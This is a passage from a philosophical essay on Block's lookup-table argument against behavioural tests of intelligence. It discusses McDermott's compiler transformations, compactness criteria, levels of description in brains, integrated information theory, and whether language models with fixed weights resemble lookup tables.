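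He starts from a program that accurately models a person, whom he calls Aunt Bertha after Block's example. It would have her beliefs and memories, though it might lack conscious experience. He asks readers only to grant that such a program may be possible. He thinks anyone who rules it out already believes that no computer could be intelligent and does not need an argument about lookup tables.

### What a tree diagram leaves open

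Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine the look-up tree inscribed on a chip. Engineers put a machine on a chip by representing each state as a physical pattern, usually a string of bits, and building circuits that turn one pattern into the next. As McDermott points out, they don't draw the machine's diagram on the chip. The diagram shows only which state follows which.

A machine with a tree-shaped diagram can still be complex. Any computer that runs for a limited time can go through only a limited number of states, and one that models a person would almost certainly never return to an earlier state, if only because it would remember more of the conversation after each remark. So the diagram of an intelligent program running for an hour would also be a tree.

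The pattern for each node could be an arbitrary number. It could be the contents of a memory that records what Aunt Bertha believes, for example that her husband is called Herb and that she is talking to someone called Pradeep about the weather, or the weights of an artificial neural network, which change as the conversation goes on. The diagram would look the same even if the machine were a combinatorial-state automaton with a separate component for each belief.

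This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the tree alone that nothing interesting happens between nodes. It does not work for Block's machine, because Block specified that it works by searching a list. McDermott accepts that he needs a separate argument for that machine.

### Turning a program into a list

A compiler is a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, and it often rewrites the code to make it run faster. If a loop performs a task once per pass, for example, the compiler may put three copies of the task inside the loop and run the loop a third as many times. The code gets longer but gives the same results, and the computer spends less time checking whether to repeat the loop. McDermott says that the route from Aunt Bertha to the table consists of changes like this one, carried to an absurd extreme.

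His program is a loop. On each pass, it reads a remark, works out a reply using its knowledge base (its store of facts and beliefs) and updates the knowledge base. A countdown stops the loop after an hour.

A much smaller program shows how the method works. Suppose a caller gives one of 1,000 names, makes two remarks, each belonging to one of ten kinds, and then asks, "What's my name?" The program stores the name in a single register and answers by printing "You are" followed by the register's contents.

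The compiler begins with *input anticipation*. Immediately after the instruction that reads the name, it inserts a test for each of the 1,000 possible names and gives each name its own copy of the rest of the program. In the copy for Pradeep, the register can only contain "Pradeep".

The next step is *partial evaluation*, in which the compiler does in advance any work whose inputs are already known. In Pradeep's copy, it replaces the instruction to consult the register with the fixed sentence "You are Pradeep". Once it has done this in all the copies, nothing reads the register any more, and the compiler can delete it. The compiler also makes the program's random choices in advance and stores the results.

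If the program is a loop, each copy still ends with an instruction to repeat the loop. *Unfolding* replaces that instruction with the contents of the loop. This exposes the instruction that reads the next remark, so the compiler can handle in advance the ten kinds of second remark, then the ten kinds of third remark, and so on.

By now the tests are nested. If the name is Pradeep, the program tests the second remark, and if that was about the weather, it tests the third. *If-raising* turns these nested tests into one long list of separate conditions. For example, if the name was Pradeep, the second remark was about the weather, the third was about football and the fourth asked for the name, the program prints "You are Pradeep". To check such conditions, the program has to store each remark as it arrives, so it now consists of a history buffer and a table of replies.

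The table needs 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 entries just to recall the caller's name.

| Version of the program | Instructions that answer the question | Changes needed to give callers named Pradeep a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1, in the register |
| After branching on the name | 1,000 | 1 |
| After also branching on the second remark | 10,000 | 10 |
| After also branching on the third remark | 100,000 | 100 |

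If an engineer overwrites "Pradeep" with "Michio" in the original program's register, the answer changes in all 100 possible continuations of the conversation. To get the same effect in the finished table, she has to edit 100 entries. She could instead change the name in the history buffer, which would redirect all 100 continuations at once, but only because the table already has 100 entries for Michio. If she writes in "Zebedee", which is not one of the 1,000 names, the original program outputs "You are Zebedee", while the table has no matching entry and outputs nothing.

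At the first step, the program stops writing the caller's name into a state that later supplies the answer. From then on, the name is a fixed part of one copy, and the conversation only determines which copy runs. One instruction in that copy still controls all 100 answers. This shared control disappears gradually, as later steps replace the one instruction with ten and then 100.

The compiler treats Aunt Bertha's knowledge base the same way, working out a new version for every branch and discarding it once the hour has run out on that branch. The name "Herb" ends up in a huge number of stored replies, one for each situation in which she would mention her husband. The replies already reflect every way her beliefs could have affected them. McDermott calls this "behaviorist heaven" because any statement about the program's beliefs now amounts to an enormous but finite list of things it would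 say.

### The size of the full table

McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. With 95 characters to choose from, that allows about 7 × 10^988 remarks, nearly all of them gibberish. He reduces the number to about 10^367 by limiting remarks to 85 words, mostly from the 10,000 most common, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. Even a table for the first remark would not fit in the observable universe, whose volume is only about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any known particle.

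He allows about 50 exchanges in an hour and estimates that the whole tree has about 10^17,500 nodes. His figures give (10^367)^50, which is 10^18,350. The correction makes the tree 10^850 times larger, but lengthens the pointer only from about 58,000 bits to 61,000 and makes no difference to his argument.

Block had estimated a much smaller number, 10^1500. He assumed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. If the judge types half of the sentences and the machine has one reply to each, a tree would need only about 10^750 branches. But the judge can also type nonsense, and the machine has to respond sensibly to that too, so Block's estimate is too low for his own machine.

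### A difference of detail or of kind

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that the earlier states of a look-up tree play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. McDermott replies that their role differs "in detail, but not 'in kind'" from that of earlier states in an ordinary program. The table never returns to an earlier state, but neither does any complicated program. The table gives the same replies if someone resets it and repeats the same remarks, but any deterministic system would do the same.

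He also thinks that people misjudge the table because they picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, and that the clerk is the wrong thing to compare with Aunt Bertha. If the judge has set three arithmetic problems, the table may be in a state that corresponds to Aunt Bertha's remembering them. It is never in a state that corresponds to remembering that it looked up its replies, just as people don't remember sending signals between parts of their brains.

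McDermott is right at the grain of whole states, as the odd-or-even tree showed. But at a finer grain, the original program carries the caller's name forward and uses it to build the answer, while the finished table uses the name only to choose between answers that are already complete. Calling this difference a mere detail assumes that the coarser grain is the one that matters, which is what the two sides disagree about.

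Compilers guarantee that a transformed program gives the same outputs as the original, but not that it goes through the same steps. For example, one program might add two numbers from 0 to 3 column by column with a carry, like the adding circuit, while another starts from the first number and counts upwards. Carried far enough, the same transformations turn both programs into the same 16-row table. The table cannot have kept both the carry and the counting, and nothing in it indicates which program it came from.

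McDermott could answer that beliefs differ from carries. Perhaps two programs that would give the same replies in every possible conversation must have the same beliefs, however they work. But that is close to the view Block's machine was meant to refute, so the transformations alone cannot establish it.

### The missing boundary

McDermott finds no plausible point in the series at which the program would stop being intelligent. An obvious reply is that a gradual change can still end in a real difference. A man can go bald by losing one hair at a time, even though no single loss makes him bald.

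McDermott would probably say that the man loses something at each step, whereas the program's abilities stay exactly the same. He considers one version of the reply, in which the program's real thinking gradually gives way to mere dispositions to say things. He notes that the usual objection to defining beliefs as dispositions was that nobody could complete the definitions, because they kept having to mention other mental states. But for a program that will last only an hour, the definition would be finite.

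That answers one objection to behaviourism but not the relevant one. A complete list of what someone would say in the next hour might tell us exactly what she believes, even if her believing consists in something else. Each step of the small example also increases the number of instructions behind Pradeep's answer, from one to ten to 100, so the lack of a sharp boundary proves little. The defender of the criterion still has to explain why this change should matter to thought and not only to the engineers who maintain the program.

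### Thinking done in advance

Another reply is that the causal interactions happened when the compiler built the table and do not happen again when the table runs. To find out what Aunt Bertha would say to a remark, the compiler has to run the part of the program that reacts to it, using the knowledge base for that branch. It does this for every remark in every possible conversation, so all the reasoning she might have done is finished before the test begins.

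If the judge asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, Aunt Bertha should take longer over the second question. McDermott therefore has the table store the time at which to print each character. The original program would calculate during the pause, while the table only waits until the stored time.

McDermott would probably answer that compilers routinely do some of a program's work before it runs. If a programmer writes 60 × 60 for the number of seconds in an hour, the compiler may replace it with 3,600, and nobody considers the program worse for it. He also says that the transformations are mindless, even if the original program has a mind.

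But this answer is hard to reconcile with the part of his paper where he refuses to let actors write the table. He begins with one actor who talks to the judge while pretending to be Aunt Bertha. Such an actor is obviously not a machine passing a test. Then he imagines 10^367 tiny actors, each of whom records a reply to one possible remark just before the judge speaks. With 10^734 actors, the recordings can stay two remarks ahead, and with enough actors the whole tree is ready in advance. He says the judge is really communicating with the actors at every stage, however long the delay.

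If we replace the actors with running copies of Aunt Bertha's program, as the compiler more or less does when it works out her replies, then by the same reasoning the finished table is a recording of what those copies thought. McDermott could reply that the copies, unlike the actors, are earlier stages of Aunt Bertha herself. But a diary also records its author's own thoughts, and opening it doesn't make them occur again.

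The actors and the compiler might produce tables with the same entries, and the two machines would then work identically. McDermott would still disqualify the actors' table as a channel for other people's thoughts, while allowing that the compiler's may be intelligent. The causal-interaction criterion treats them alike because it considers only what happens inside each machine while it is running. Block would too, since he thinks the table would be unintelligent even if it had come about by accident.

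### One register or a hundred entries

The defender can also say that deleting the register removed a common cause of the answers, the kind of cause that distinguishes Wendy from Sara. McDermott would probably reply that the information is still there. However the conversation continues, the table calls a caller named Pradeep by his name, so it remembers the name by the only standard a judge could apply. If the judge says, "Sorry, it's Michio," the table also has replies for that.

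The adding circuit's carry helps to produce the answer whether or not anyone ever sets it by hand, so it would be a mistake to dismiss an intervention just because nobody will carry it out. He therefore couldn't dismiss what would happen if an engineer tampered with the entries by replying that nobody will do so during the hour.

This reply is stronger than the appeal to gradual change because it identifies what the table has lost. But its case that the loss matters depends on Evans's view that each belief has to draw on capacities it shares with others. Someone who doesn't accept that view can agree with McDermott about everything in the example and still regard the register as just a convenient way to save space.

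### Using size instead of grain

Saving space may be more important than it sounds. A table that adds two n-bit numbers needs 4^n rows, while an adding circuit built like the small one needs 5n − 3 gates.

This difference does not depend on how finely we describe the two devices. Counting the bit lines or rearranging the decoder changes the totals, but the table still grows exponentially and the circuit still grows in proportion to n. Aaronson (2011) makes a similar point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, where he notes that whether a problem takes exponential resources hardly ever depends on low-level details such as how many tapes a machine has. So one could require a thinker to be compact instead of looking for the right level of detail at which to describe it.

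*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) proposes that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. Shieber denies that this condition is ad hoc, because it is a precise way of saying that the system has not memorized its replies. McDermott attributes a related proposal to *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (Dowe and Hajek 1997), which would require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world.

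Shieber argues that a conversation can provide evidence that a machine is compact, even though compactness is a fact about its insides. One successful conversation is weak evidence, since the machine could have a single lucky script. But a machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible tests would have about one chance in 10^27 of doing well on three-quarters of 1,000 tests chosen at random. He then assumes that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits, which is a generous limit. A table of that size could cover only about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech.

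In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also accounts for the time signals take to cross the machine, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit for a machine a mile in radius would be less than six seconds.

Shieber grants that a larger table is logically possible. He offers his condition only as sufficient for intelligence, so it does not imply that a table lacks intelligence. To explain why the table doesn't think, one would have to add that compactness is also necessary.

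Aaronson describes why a program's size might matter. To explain how a compact program could hold a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. The register is a modest example, because one stored name replaces 100,000 entries. But he is reluctant to conclude that a program has a mind because it is compact. On this explanation, the concepts and the reasoning seem to be what matters, and small size is evidence of them.

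### Growth postponed and growth avoided

Block had already considered a requirement of this kind and thought it faced a dilemma. If an intelligent system only has to postpone exponential growth long enough to get through the test, then his machine, or a version that needs fewer resources, might qualify. If the system has to avoid such growth altogether, then people might not qualify, because human minds may also use methods that would eventually need impossible resources and succeed only because the tasks they face are short enough.

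The second half of the dilemma is weaker against Shieber's version. Block was discussing the growth of search, such as the number of moves a chess player has to consider. Shieber points out that storage grows exponentially in Block's machine. People may well face rapidly growing searches, but their brains don't have to double in size for every extra bit of conversation.

The first half depends on how much a designer could economise. Block suggests restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified form of the language, and letting the machine get bored or confused as people do. It could also borrow tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning "you" into "me". But even 850 words can form about 4 × 10^58 strings of 20 words, counting ungrammatical ones. Three such remarks give more than 10^175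 possibilities, and Shieber cites work in physics that puts the universe's limit at about 10^120 bits.

McDermott says that tricks such as storing names in registers would not shrink the tree much. A machine with enough tricks to last an hour would have to keep track of topics, represent what it knew and use the same knowledge in many replies, and it would no longer be obvious that such a machine was unintelligent. So Block's dilemma does not show that a compact table could pass the test without becoming something more than a table.

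Compactness also needs a definition of size. The table made from Aunt Bertha's program has an extremely short description: the program plus the instructions for transforming it. If size meant the length of the shortest description, the table would be almost as compact as the program, even though it would not fit in the universe. Shieber avoids this problem by measuring size as the amount of storage required.

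A different problem with his measure is that a single machine has a fixed amount of storage and no rate of growth. He therefore compares the machine's storage with the length of the conversations it can handle. Roughly, a machine has not simply memorized its replies if it can keep conversing for longer than a table of stored replies of the same size could. A table of transitions for a whole person would pass, because it could respond indefinitely with a fixed memory. The compactness condition is therefore no stricter in this respect than the causal-interaction criterion.

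McDermott's series contains a more awkward case, in which the compiler stops after expanding the first 25 of Aunt Bertha's 50 exchanges. The resulting machine has about 10^9,175 branches, each ending in a working copy of her program with its own knowledge base. It only looks up replies for the first half-hour, and then it begins to reason. A complete table with the same number of entries would run out after 25 exchanges, but this machine lasts for 50, so by Shieber's comparison it has not simply memorized its replies. One could require a machine to outlast the table by a larger margin, but any particular margin would be arbitrary. It would be more natural to say that the machine thinks only in the second half-hour. But that requires dividing its operation into stages and asking what its states are doing in each, which again raises the problem of choosing a grain.

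## A brain and a computer that simulates it

The causal-interaction criterion can distinguish thinkers from lookup tables only if brains meet it. Whether they do depends on the level of detail at which a system's states are described. If the description is too coarse, a brain has no interacting states, and if it is too fine, everything has them.

### Whole brains and single particles

A description of a brain by its total state has no parts that could interact. It also leaves out much of what neurologists want to explain. After a stroke, for example, a patient may be unable to name objects but still able to do arithmetic. To explain this, we have to divide the brain into parts, only some of which the stroke damaged.

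Particles interact in brains, memory chips and rocks alike, so every object has causally interacting internal states if the states of its particles count. Descriptions of particles can also be poor explanations. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The positions of all the air's particles would let us predict that the thermostat will read 20°C, but the reading required only that the air be at that temperature, and many other arrangements of particles would have met that condition. Similarly, a signal that reaches a neuron may be enough to make it fire, even though random motion makes the exact exchange of ions unpredictable.

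Block's particle-tracking computer starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including how light from a screen will affect your typing fingers. It could control a robot that did whatever you would do. Unlike a lookup table, it might need no more equipment to run for a decade than for an hour. Its numbers also depend on one another just as your particles do. Yet Block thinks the machine only calculates trajectories, even when it simulates you doing philosophy. If he is right, matching a thinker particle by particle is not enough for thought. It isn't necessary either, since no two people match in this way.

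Block adds two more machines, one that simulates your neurons and one that simulates your psychology. When the second is asked to name your favourite philosopher, it deduces from a description of your mental mechanisms that you would say "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it. Block compares it with a tiny person inside the robot who speaks only Chinese and works out the same answer from a manual, without needing to understand the question. Block calls all three machines "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his argument is incomplete.

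William Lycan objected that Block's earlier example, a robot controlled by an army of people, misleads us by making us look too closely. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, you would see molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block accepts that this changes people's intuitions, but replies that a version in which one person does all the work avoids the objection. He does not deny that some machines run by tiny people are intelligent, but he thinks the one with the manual is not, because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among our mental states.

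That reason is a form of the causal-interaction criterion, and it too depends on the grain at which the system is described. Suppose a computer stores a number for the activity of each of your neurons. If neuron A excites neuron B, the processor reads A's number, multiplies it by the strength of the connection and adds the result to B's. If an engineer raises A's number, B's rises too, just as B would fire more if she stimulated A. So the stored numbers affect one another as the neurons do. But no transistors connect only A's number to B's, because every number goes through the same few arithmetic circuits.

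### Levels between the two

David Marr, a neuroscientist, described three levels of explanation in *Vision* (1982). At the top level, we explain what a device computes and why. At the middle level, we explain how it represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. At the bottom level, we explain how physical parts carry out those steps. One of his examples was a cash register, which adds prices. It could add Arabic numerals by starting with the rightmost digits and carrying, and it could do this with either gears or transistors.

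The addition table and the adding circuit are the same at Marr's top level, since both add. They differ at the middle level, the level of procedure, because only the circuit carries digits. This gives a defender of the criterion a reason to apply it at the middle level, and Marr separated the levels for reasons unrelated to Blockhead. But a procedure can be described in more or less detail. One of its steps can itself be a whole procedure, as when each gate of an adder is a small lookup table.

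In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn used the term *functional architecture* for the basic operations that a mind's hardware provides. In his view, two systems carry out the same mental process only if they go through the same steps, built from the same basic operations. He proposed that an operation is not basic if a person's beliefs or goals can change how it works in a way that makes sense given their content. For example, a line with outward-pointing fins looks longer than an equal line with inward-pointing ones, even to someone who has just measured them, so the process behind the illusion seems to belong to the architecture. Her judgement about the lengths changes as soon as she trusts the ruler, so it does not seem to be part of the architecture.

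We can apply Pylyshyn's test to a table that holds conversations. Nothing the judge types will change how the decoder turns an address into an active word line, so the decoder is part of the architecture. The latch is too, and a defender therefore has an independent reason to ignore both. The pointer is harder to dismiss, because it moves when the judge says that Aunt Bertha's house has burned down, and the later replies change as they would for someone who believed him. The defender cannot answer that the table has no beliefs, because the criterion was supposed to help explain why it has none. Pylyshyn's test therefore removes much of the hardware from the granularity objection but leaves the pointer.

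### The ant's way home

Some abilities are hard to explain by stored responses at any of these levels. Gallistel and King discuss several in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), including the desert ant's return to its nest. The ant wanders a long way in search of food, then runs almost straight home. If an experimenter moves it before it starts home, it runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from its old position, so it can't be following a trail.

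Gallistel and King argue that an animal cannot store a response for every situation it might meet, because there are far too many. A simplified ant shows how quickly the number grows. Suppose its outward journey has 100 steps, each in one of eight directions. There are 8^100 such journeys, or about 2 × 10^90, so it could not store a way home for each. But it only needs to keep track of how far it has gone east and how far north:

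new total = old total + latest step

Each of the two distances lies between −100 and 100, so there are 40,401 possible totals, and 16 bits are enough to store any one of them. The total is an intermediate result, like the carry, rather than a restatement of the input, because many different journeys lead to the same total.

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf came close to changing such a result by hand in *The Ant Odometer* (2006). They let ants walk 10 metres to food, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before searching for the nest, while those with shortened legs walked less than six. The ants had apparently kept something like a count of their strides.

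These numbers count against a table of replies, but not against a table of transitions. Our simplified ant could update its total using a lookup table with 40,401 × 8 = 323,208 entries. It could not have learned the entries one at a time, since ants get home from places they have never visited, but it might have inherited them. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the ant has a state that summarises its journey, but does not show how its brain updates that state.

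Gallistel and King draw the stronger conclusion that brains must have a memory they can write to and read from, as a computer does, and that changes in the strength of connections between neurons are poorly suited to providing it. Many neuroscientists disagree. *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain* (Stone and colleagues 2017) proposes a circuit in which several groups of neurons each add up the distance travelled in one direction. In that model, no single neuron holds the total, so a description at the level of single neurons would be too fine-grained to show it.

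### A part of the brain that may work like a table

Marr also proposed that the cerebellum works rather like a table. This part of the brain, at the back of the head, helps coordinate movement and has more neurons than the cortex. Marr's *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (1969) and James Albus's *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (1971) suggested similar accounts of how it works. Huge numbers of tiny granule cells each respond to a particular combination of incoming signals, much as a word line responds to an address. Their fibres connect to larger Purkinje cells, which produce the output. The strengths of these connections act as the stored entries, and they change in response to error signals from another kind of fibre.

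Albus then used the idea to control a robot arm. His *Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller*, or CMAC (1975), finds the command for each joint by consulting a table instead of solving equations. Unlike an ordinary table, it stores each output across several entries. In a small version, each input might select four entries, which are added to give the output. Neighbouring inputs would share three of the four, inputs two apart would share two, and inputs four apart would share none. If training adds 1 to each entry for input 7, the output for 7 rises by 4, the outputs for 6 and 8 by 3, and those for 5 and 9 by 2.

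So CMAC's entries are not independent, and it can respond sensibly to new inputs if they are close to ones it was trained on. Each entry slightly resembles Wendy's state for a word, since changing the entry changes several answers together. But those answers are related only by the closeness of their inputs, and no entry stands for something that distant inputs share.

The table is at best a rough model of the cerebellum. Later researchers kept the idea that the cerebellum learns by adjusting connections, but many now compare it to a filter. *The Cerebellar Microcircuit as an Adaptive Filter* (Dean, Porrill and colleagues 2010) describes Purkinje cells as adding up signals that vary over time, each with an adjustable weight. Marr and Albus had also expected only a few granule cells to be active at once, but Giovannucci and colleagues (2017) recorded activity in a large share of them in mice.

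Even if it were accurate, it would not show that people fail the criterion. A few people have been born without a cerebellum, and they can think, although they have trouble with movement and speech. This suggests applying the criterion to the whole system. However, a whole system could then pass because of a part that has nothing to do with its apparent thinking, such as an unused pocket calculator wired into Block's machine. The defender should therefore require interaction among the states that produce the behaviour we take as a sign of thought.

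### Whether the internal wiring matters

Pelczar holds that a brain's beliefs, desires and intelligence consist in the activity of its sensory and motor neurons, together with how the motor neurons depend on earlier states of the sensory ones. The internal wiring, which is everything in between, matters only because it produces this dependence. He thinks a spreadsheet that produced the same dependence would work just as well, so he denies that thought requires any particular kind of interaction inside the brain.

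He has two main arguments. The first is that our beliefs and desires are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we normally treat as evidence of them. He counts the behaviour's immediate causes, and whatever directly sustains the disposition to behave that way, as primarily responsible. A brain's input-output properties fit this description, so they are its beliefs and desires. The second argument is that natural selection shaped brains primarily to think and primarily to make bodies behave advantageously. It could shape brains to produce advantageous behaviour only by selecting them for their input-output properties, so thinking must consist in those properties.

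Pelczar recognises that both arguments leave room for an objection. Beliefs might be states further back in the brain that produce the input-output properties, and thinking might depend on how a brain guides behaviour as well as on whether it does. He therefore has to show that nobody has a good reason to set any condition on the wiring.

One possible reason is that reasoning requires beliefs to depend on one another. Someone who infers that the sun is about to rise must believe it because she believes that the rooster is crowing and that the rooster crows only at sunrise. Pelczar replies that Blockhead's input-output states depend on one another just as ours do. They do depend on one another as whole states, like S1 and S2 in the odd-or-even tree, but a defender who requires states with parts will not accept this reply.

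Pelczar also considers a case he calls deep brain double-switching. Suppose some part of your brain, X, is in one state when you believe a claim and in another when you believe its opposite. A surgeon flips X and simultaneously alters its connections so that the flip has no effect on the rest of your brain. You go on talking and acting as before. Pelczar thinks your belief has not changed. He compares X to a wooden rod that normally spins a magnet but has come loose, so that turning it no longer generates a field.

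This is a good objection to the view that a belief is just the state of some region, regardless of its connections. It is weaker against the causal-interaction criterion, on which a state matters because of what it helps to produce. The surgeon has removed X's normal effects, so a defender of the criterion can agree with Pelczar that flipping X changes nothing.

Pelczar's last case, which is about consciousness, imagines Blocky, whose brain is exactly like yours except that a spreadsheet workbook replaces the visual cortex. A switch exchanges the workbook for your natural visual cortex. Pelczar argues that flipping the switch cannot change what Blocky believes, because the workbook and the cortex have the same inputs and outputs. But Blocky would almost certainly notice a sudden change in his visual experience, so Pelczar concludes that the experience must stay the same. The premise about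 belief depends on Pelczar's earlier arguments, and someone who rejects those can reject it.

On the question of whether he thinks, Blocky is like a person whose cerebellum is a lookup table. Most of his brain still works in the ordinary way, so we are hardly tempted to say that he cannot think. If we replaced every region with its own workbook, signals would still pass between regions, just as an adder made of small lookup tables still has a carry. Those signals would disappear only if we merged all the workbooks into one. A defender can therefore accept that Blocky thinks without accepting that Blockhead does.

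### Letting the causes choose the grain

So far, every reason for choosing a grain has come from what we want to explain. Another approach is to measure how strong the causal relations are at each grain. In 2013, Hoel and his co-authors proposed a theory of this kind, called *causal emergence*. They imagine putting a system into each of its possible states, and measure how reliably each state leads to its own distinctive effect. A coarser description can score higher than a finer one, because grouping states may remove randomness.

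Suppose a system has four states. States 0, 1 and 2 each lead to 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, while state 3 always leads back to itself. Hoel's 2025 version adds *determinism* and *specificity*, which each range from 0 to 1, and subtracts 1. Determinism is highest when each state has only one possible next state, and specificity is highest when different states have different effects.

| Grouping of the states | Score | Gain over the previous grouping |
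|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 all separate | 0.41 | |
| 0 and 1 together, 2 and 3 separate | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 0, 1 and 2 together, 3 separate | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Under the 2013 theory, only the last grouping would count, because it has the strongest causal relations. Hoel now considers this a mistake, because many systems work at several scales at once. A brain has neurons, small columns of neurons and large regions, and a computer has circuits, machine code and an operating system. The new theory counts the gain from each grouping, including the one in the middle row of the table. It also measures how widely a system's causal workings are spread across its scales.

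Hoel's theory of causal emergence gives an independent reason to describe a memory chip by its bits, because they lead to one another more reliably than exact voltages do, but it doesn't remove the latch, decoder or pointer. A high score isn't a sign of thought. A clock hand that moves through 12 positions in order gets the maximum score, because each position leads to its own successor. The theory also still involves some choice, since according to *Emergence* (2025) it requires a strategy for grouping states beforehand, and the new version calculates its gains along a path of groupings that someone has chosen.

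Integrated information theory goes further and selects a single set of parts at a single grain. Giulio Tononi developed it as a theory of consciousness, based on what experience is like. For example, the theory holds that every experience is a unified whole with a definite border, so its physical basis should be too. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) describes a procedure that starts with a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, in their current state. The first step is to calculate how strongly that state specifies the set's own previous and next states. The set is then divided where the division makes the least difference, and what is lost is its integrated information, φ. The set with the highest φ counts as conscious, and no set that overlaps with it does.

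Under the theory, the right grain is also the one that gives the whole set the highest φ. To find it, one can combine several small units into a larger one, or several brief moments into a longer one, and calculate φ again. In a brain, the units might be proteins, synapses, neurons or groups of neurons. Nobody can yet calculate which, because the number of states and possible cuts grows exponentially with the number of units. Albantakis (2025) reports in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that a typical worked example has three to six units.

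This removes the observer's choice, at least in principle. It also gives a definite answer for some simple hardware. The addition chip passes signals from latch to decoder to output, and no signal travels back, so the chip as a whole has no integrated information. Albantakis gives a similar reason why, on this theory, the cerebellum does not contribute to experience. Its anatomy is modular, and signals mostly run through it in one direction.

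Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to computers in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They modelled pairs of small systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other perfectly. They found that, according to the theory, the two were not equivalent in consciousness, whatever the simulated system did. They conclude that a computer might simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

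According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer's physical connections would probably make it break up into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. The simulated neurons cannot each count as a large unit, because Tononi and Boly require such units to be integrated internally and not to overlap, and all the simulated neurons share one processor. Under the theory, a silicon brain with separate parts connected like neurons could still be conscious.

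This grain is too restrictive for a defender of the causal-interaction criterion, who wants to exclude a table of replies but not a computer that goes through a thinker's reasoning step by step. On Chalmers's account of implementation, such a computer can have the same interacting components as the brain it simulates. Integrated information theory concerns the circuits that hold and update those components, and at that level the computer no longer resembles the brain. Under this theory, two versions of the prime tester might even differ if one has a single large memory and the other has a small memory for each bit, although their registers go through the same states.

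Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that the theory also counts a simple two-dimensional grid as conscious, but not a single line of the same elements. Tononi accepts this result.

None of this shows that the theory is wrong about consciousness. Its supporters do not offer it as a theory of thought, and Tononi and Boly expect that computers may soon do everything people do without experiencing anything. They choose one grain because an experience has one definite border, but it is much less clear that a train of thought has one. A person working out a sum may rely on neurons, on groups of neurons that stand for numbers, and on figures she has written on paper. Tononi and Boly allow that grains with a higher φ than most finer or coarser ones can help explain how a brain works, even if they play no part in consciousness. A criterion for thought could use several such grains,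 but then someone would have to decide which ones mattered.

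## A language model with fixed weights

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. It divides the text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The program then adds the user's next message to the end of the same text. The model's *context* is the text it can take in at once.

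At this coarse level of description, the model has the same form as Block's string-searcher. It is a fixed function from the conversation so far to the next piece of text, and the context is its history buffer. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, points out that each query feeds the whole previous conversation back into the model, and that the same text always produces the same probabilities. In principle, someone could run the model on every possible context and store the results in a table. A user who talked to the table would get the same replies.

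### Weights written in advance

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's complaint that a look-up tree is mostly static seems to apply to the model too. A network's *weights* are numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Training adjusts them, but developers normally leave them fixed once the model is in use. During a conversation, only the *activations*, the values that the units take for a particular text, vary. The weights would be the same if the conversation had gone differently, and they already determine how the model would respond to remarks that nobody will ever make. If a table fails because only its active node varies, a network should fail for the same reason, since only its activations vary.

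A stricter definition of "static" doesn't separate language models from lookup tables either. Hoel calls a system static if the same input can never produce different outputs at different times, leaving aside randomness and changes that the inputs did not cause. A language model is static if its context counts as part of the input, but not if the context counts as part of the machine, because "What's my name?" then gets different answers in different conversations. The pointer in a conversational table is more obviously inside the machine than a context is, so this definition could even make a table less static than a language model.

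The sundial comparison works better for defenders of the causal-interaction criterion, because a language model uses the same weights to reply on Monday and on Tuesday.

### 27 billion weights and 10^5,000 rows

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context length of 1,000 tokens. A table with a row for every full context would need 100,000^1,000 rows, or 10^5,000. Google's Gemma 3 models have between 270 million and 27 billion weights, according to *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026). The table would have more than 10^4,989 rows for each weight in the largest of these models. Doubling the context length would square the number of rows, but the model could keep the same number of weights.

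A network this small can't reproduce most possible tables. If each weight takes 16 bits, there are about 10^(1.3 × 10^11) ways to set all 27 billion weights, but there are 10^(5 × 10^5,000) ways to fill the table with one token in each row. So nobody could choose the model's response to each context independently, as Block's programmers could. Changing a single weight will usually affect the model's responses to a vast number of contexts.

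However, a network with random weights would be just as compact, and it would output gibberish. A model's compactness shows that its responses share causes, but not that any of those causes is an intermediate result. We have to look at what the model's parts do to find out whether it computes intermediate results.

Zahedi and colleagues studied Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, which has 34 layers. For each token in the context, the model keeps a list of 2,560 numbers, called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads these lists and adds to the numbers in them. One part of the layer, called attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and another part works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

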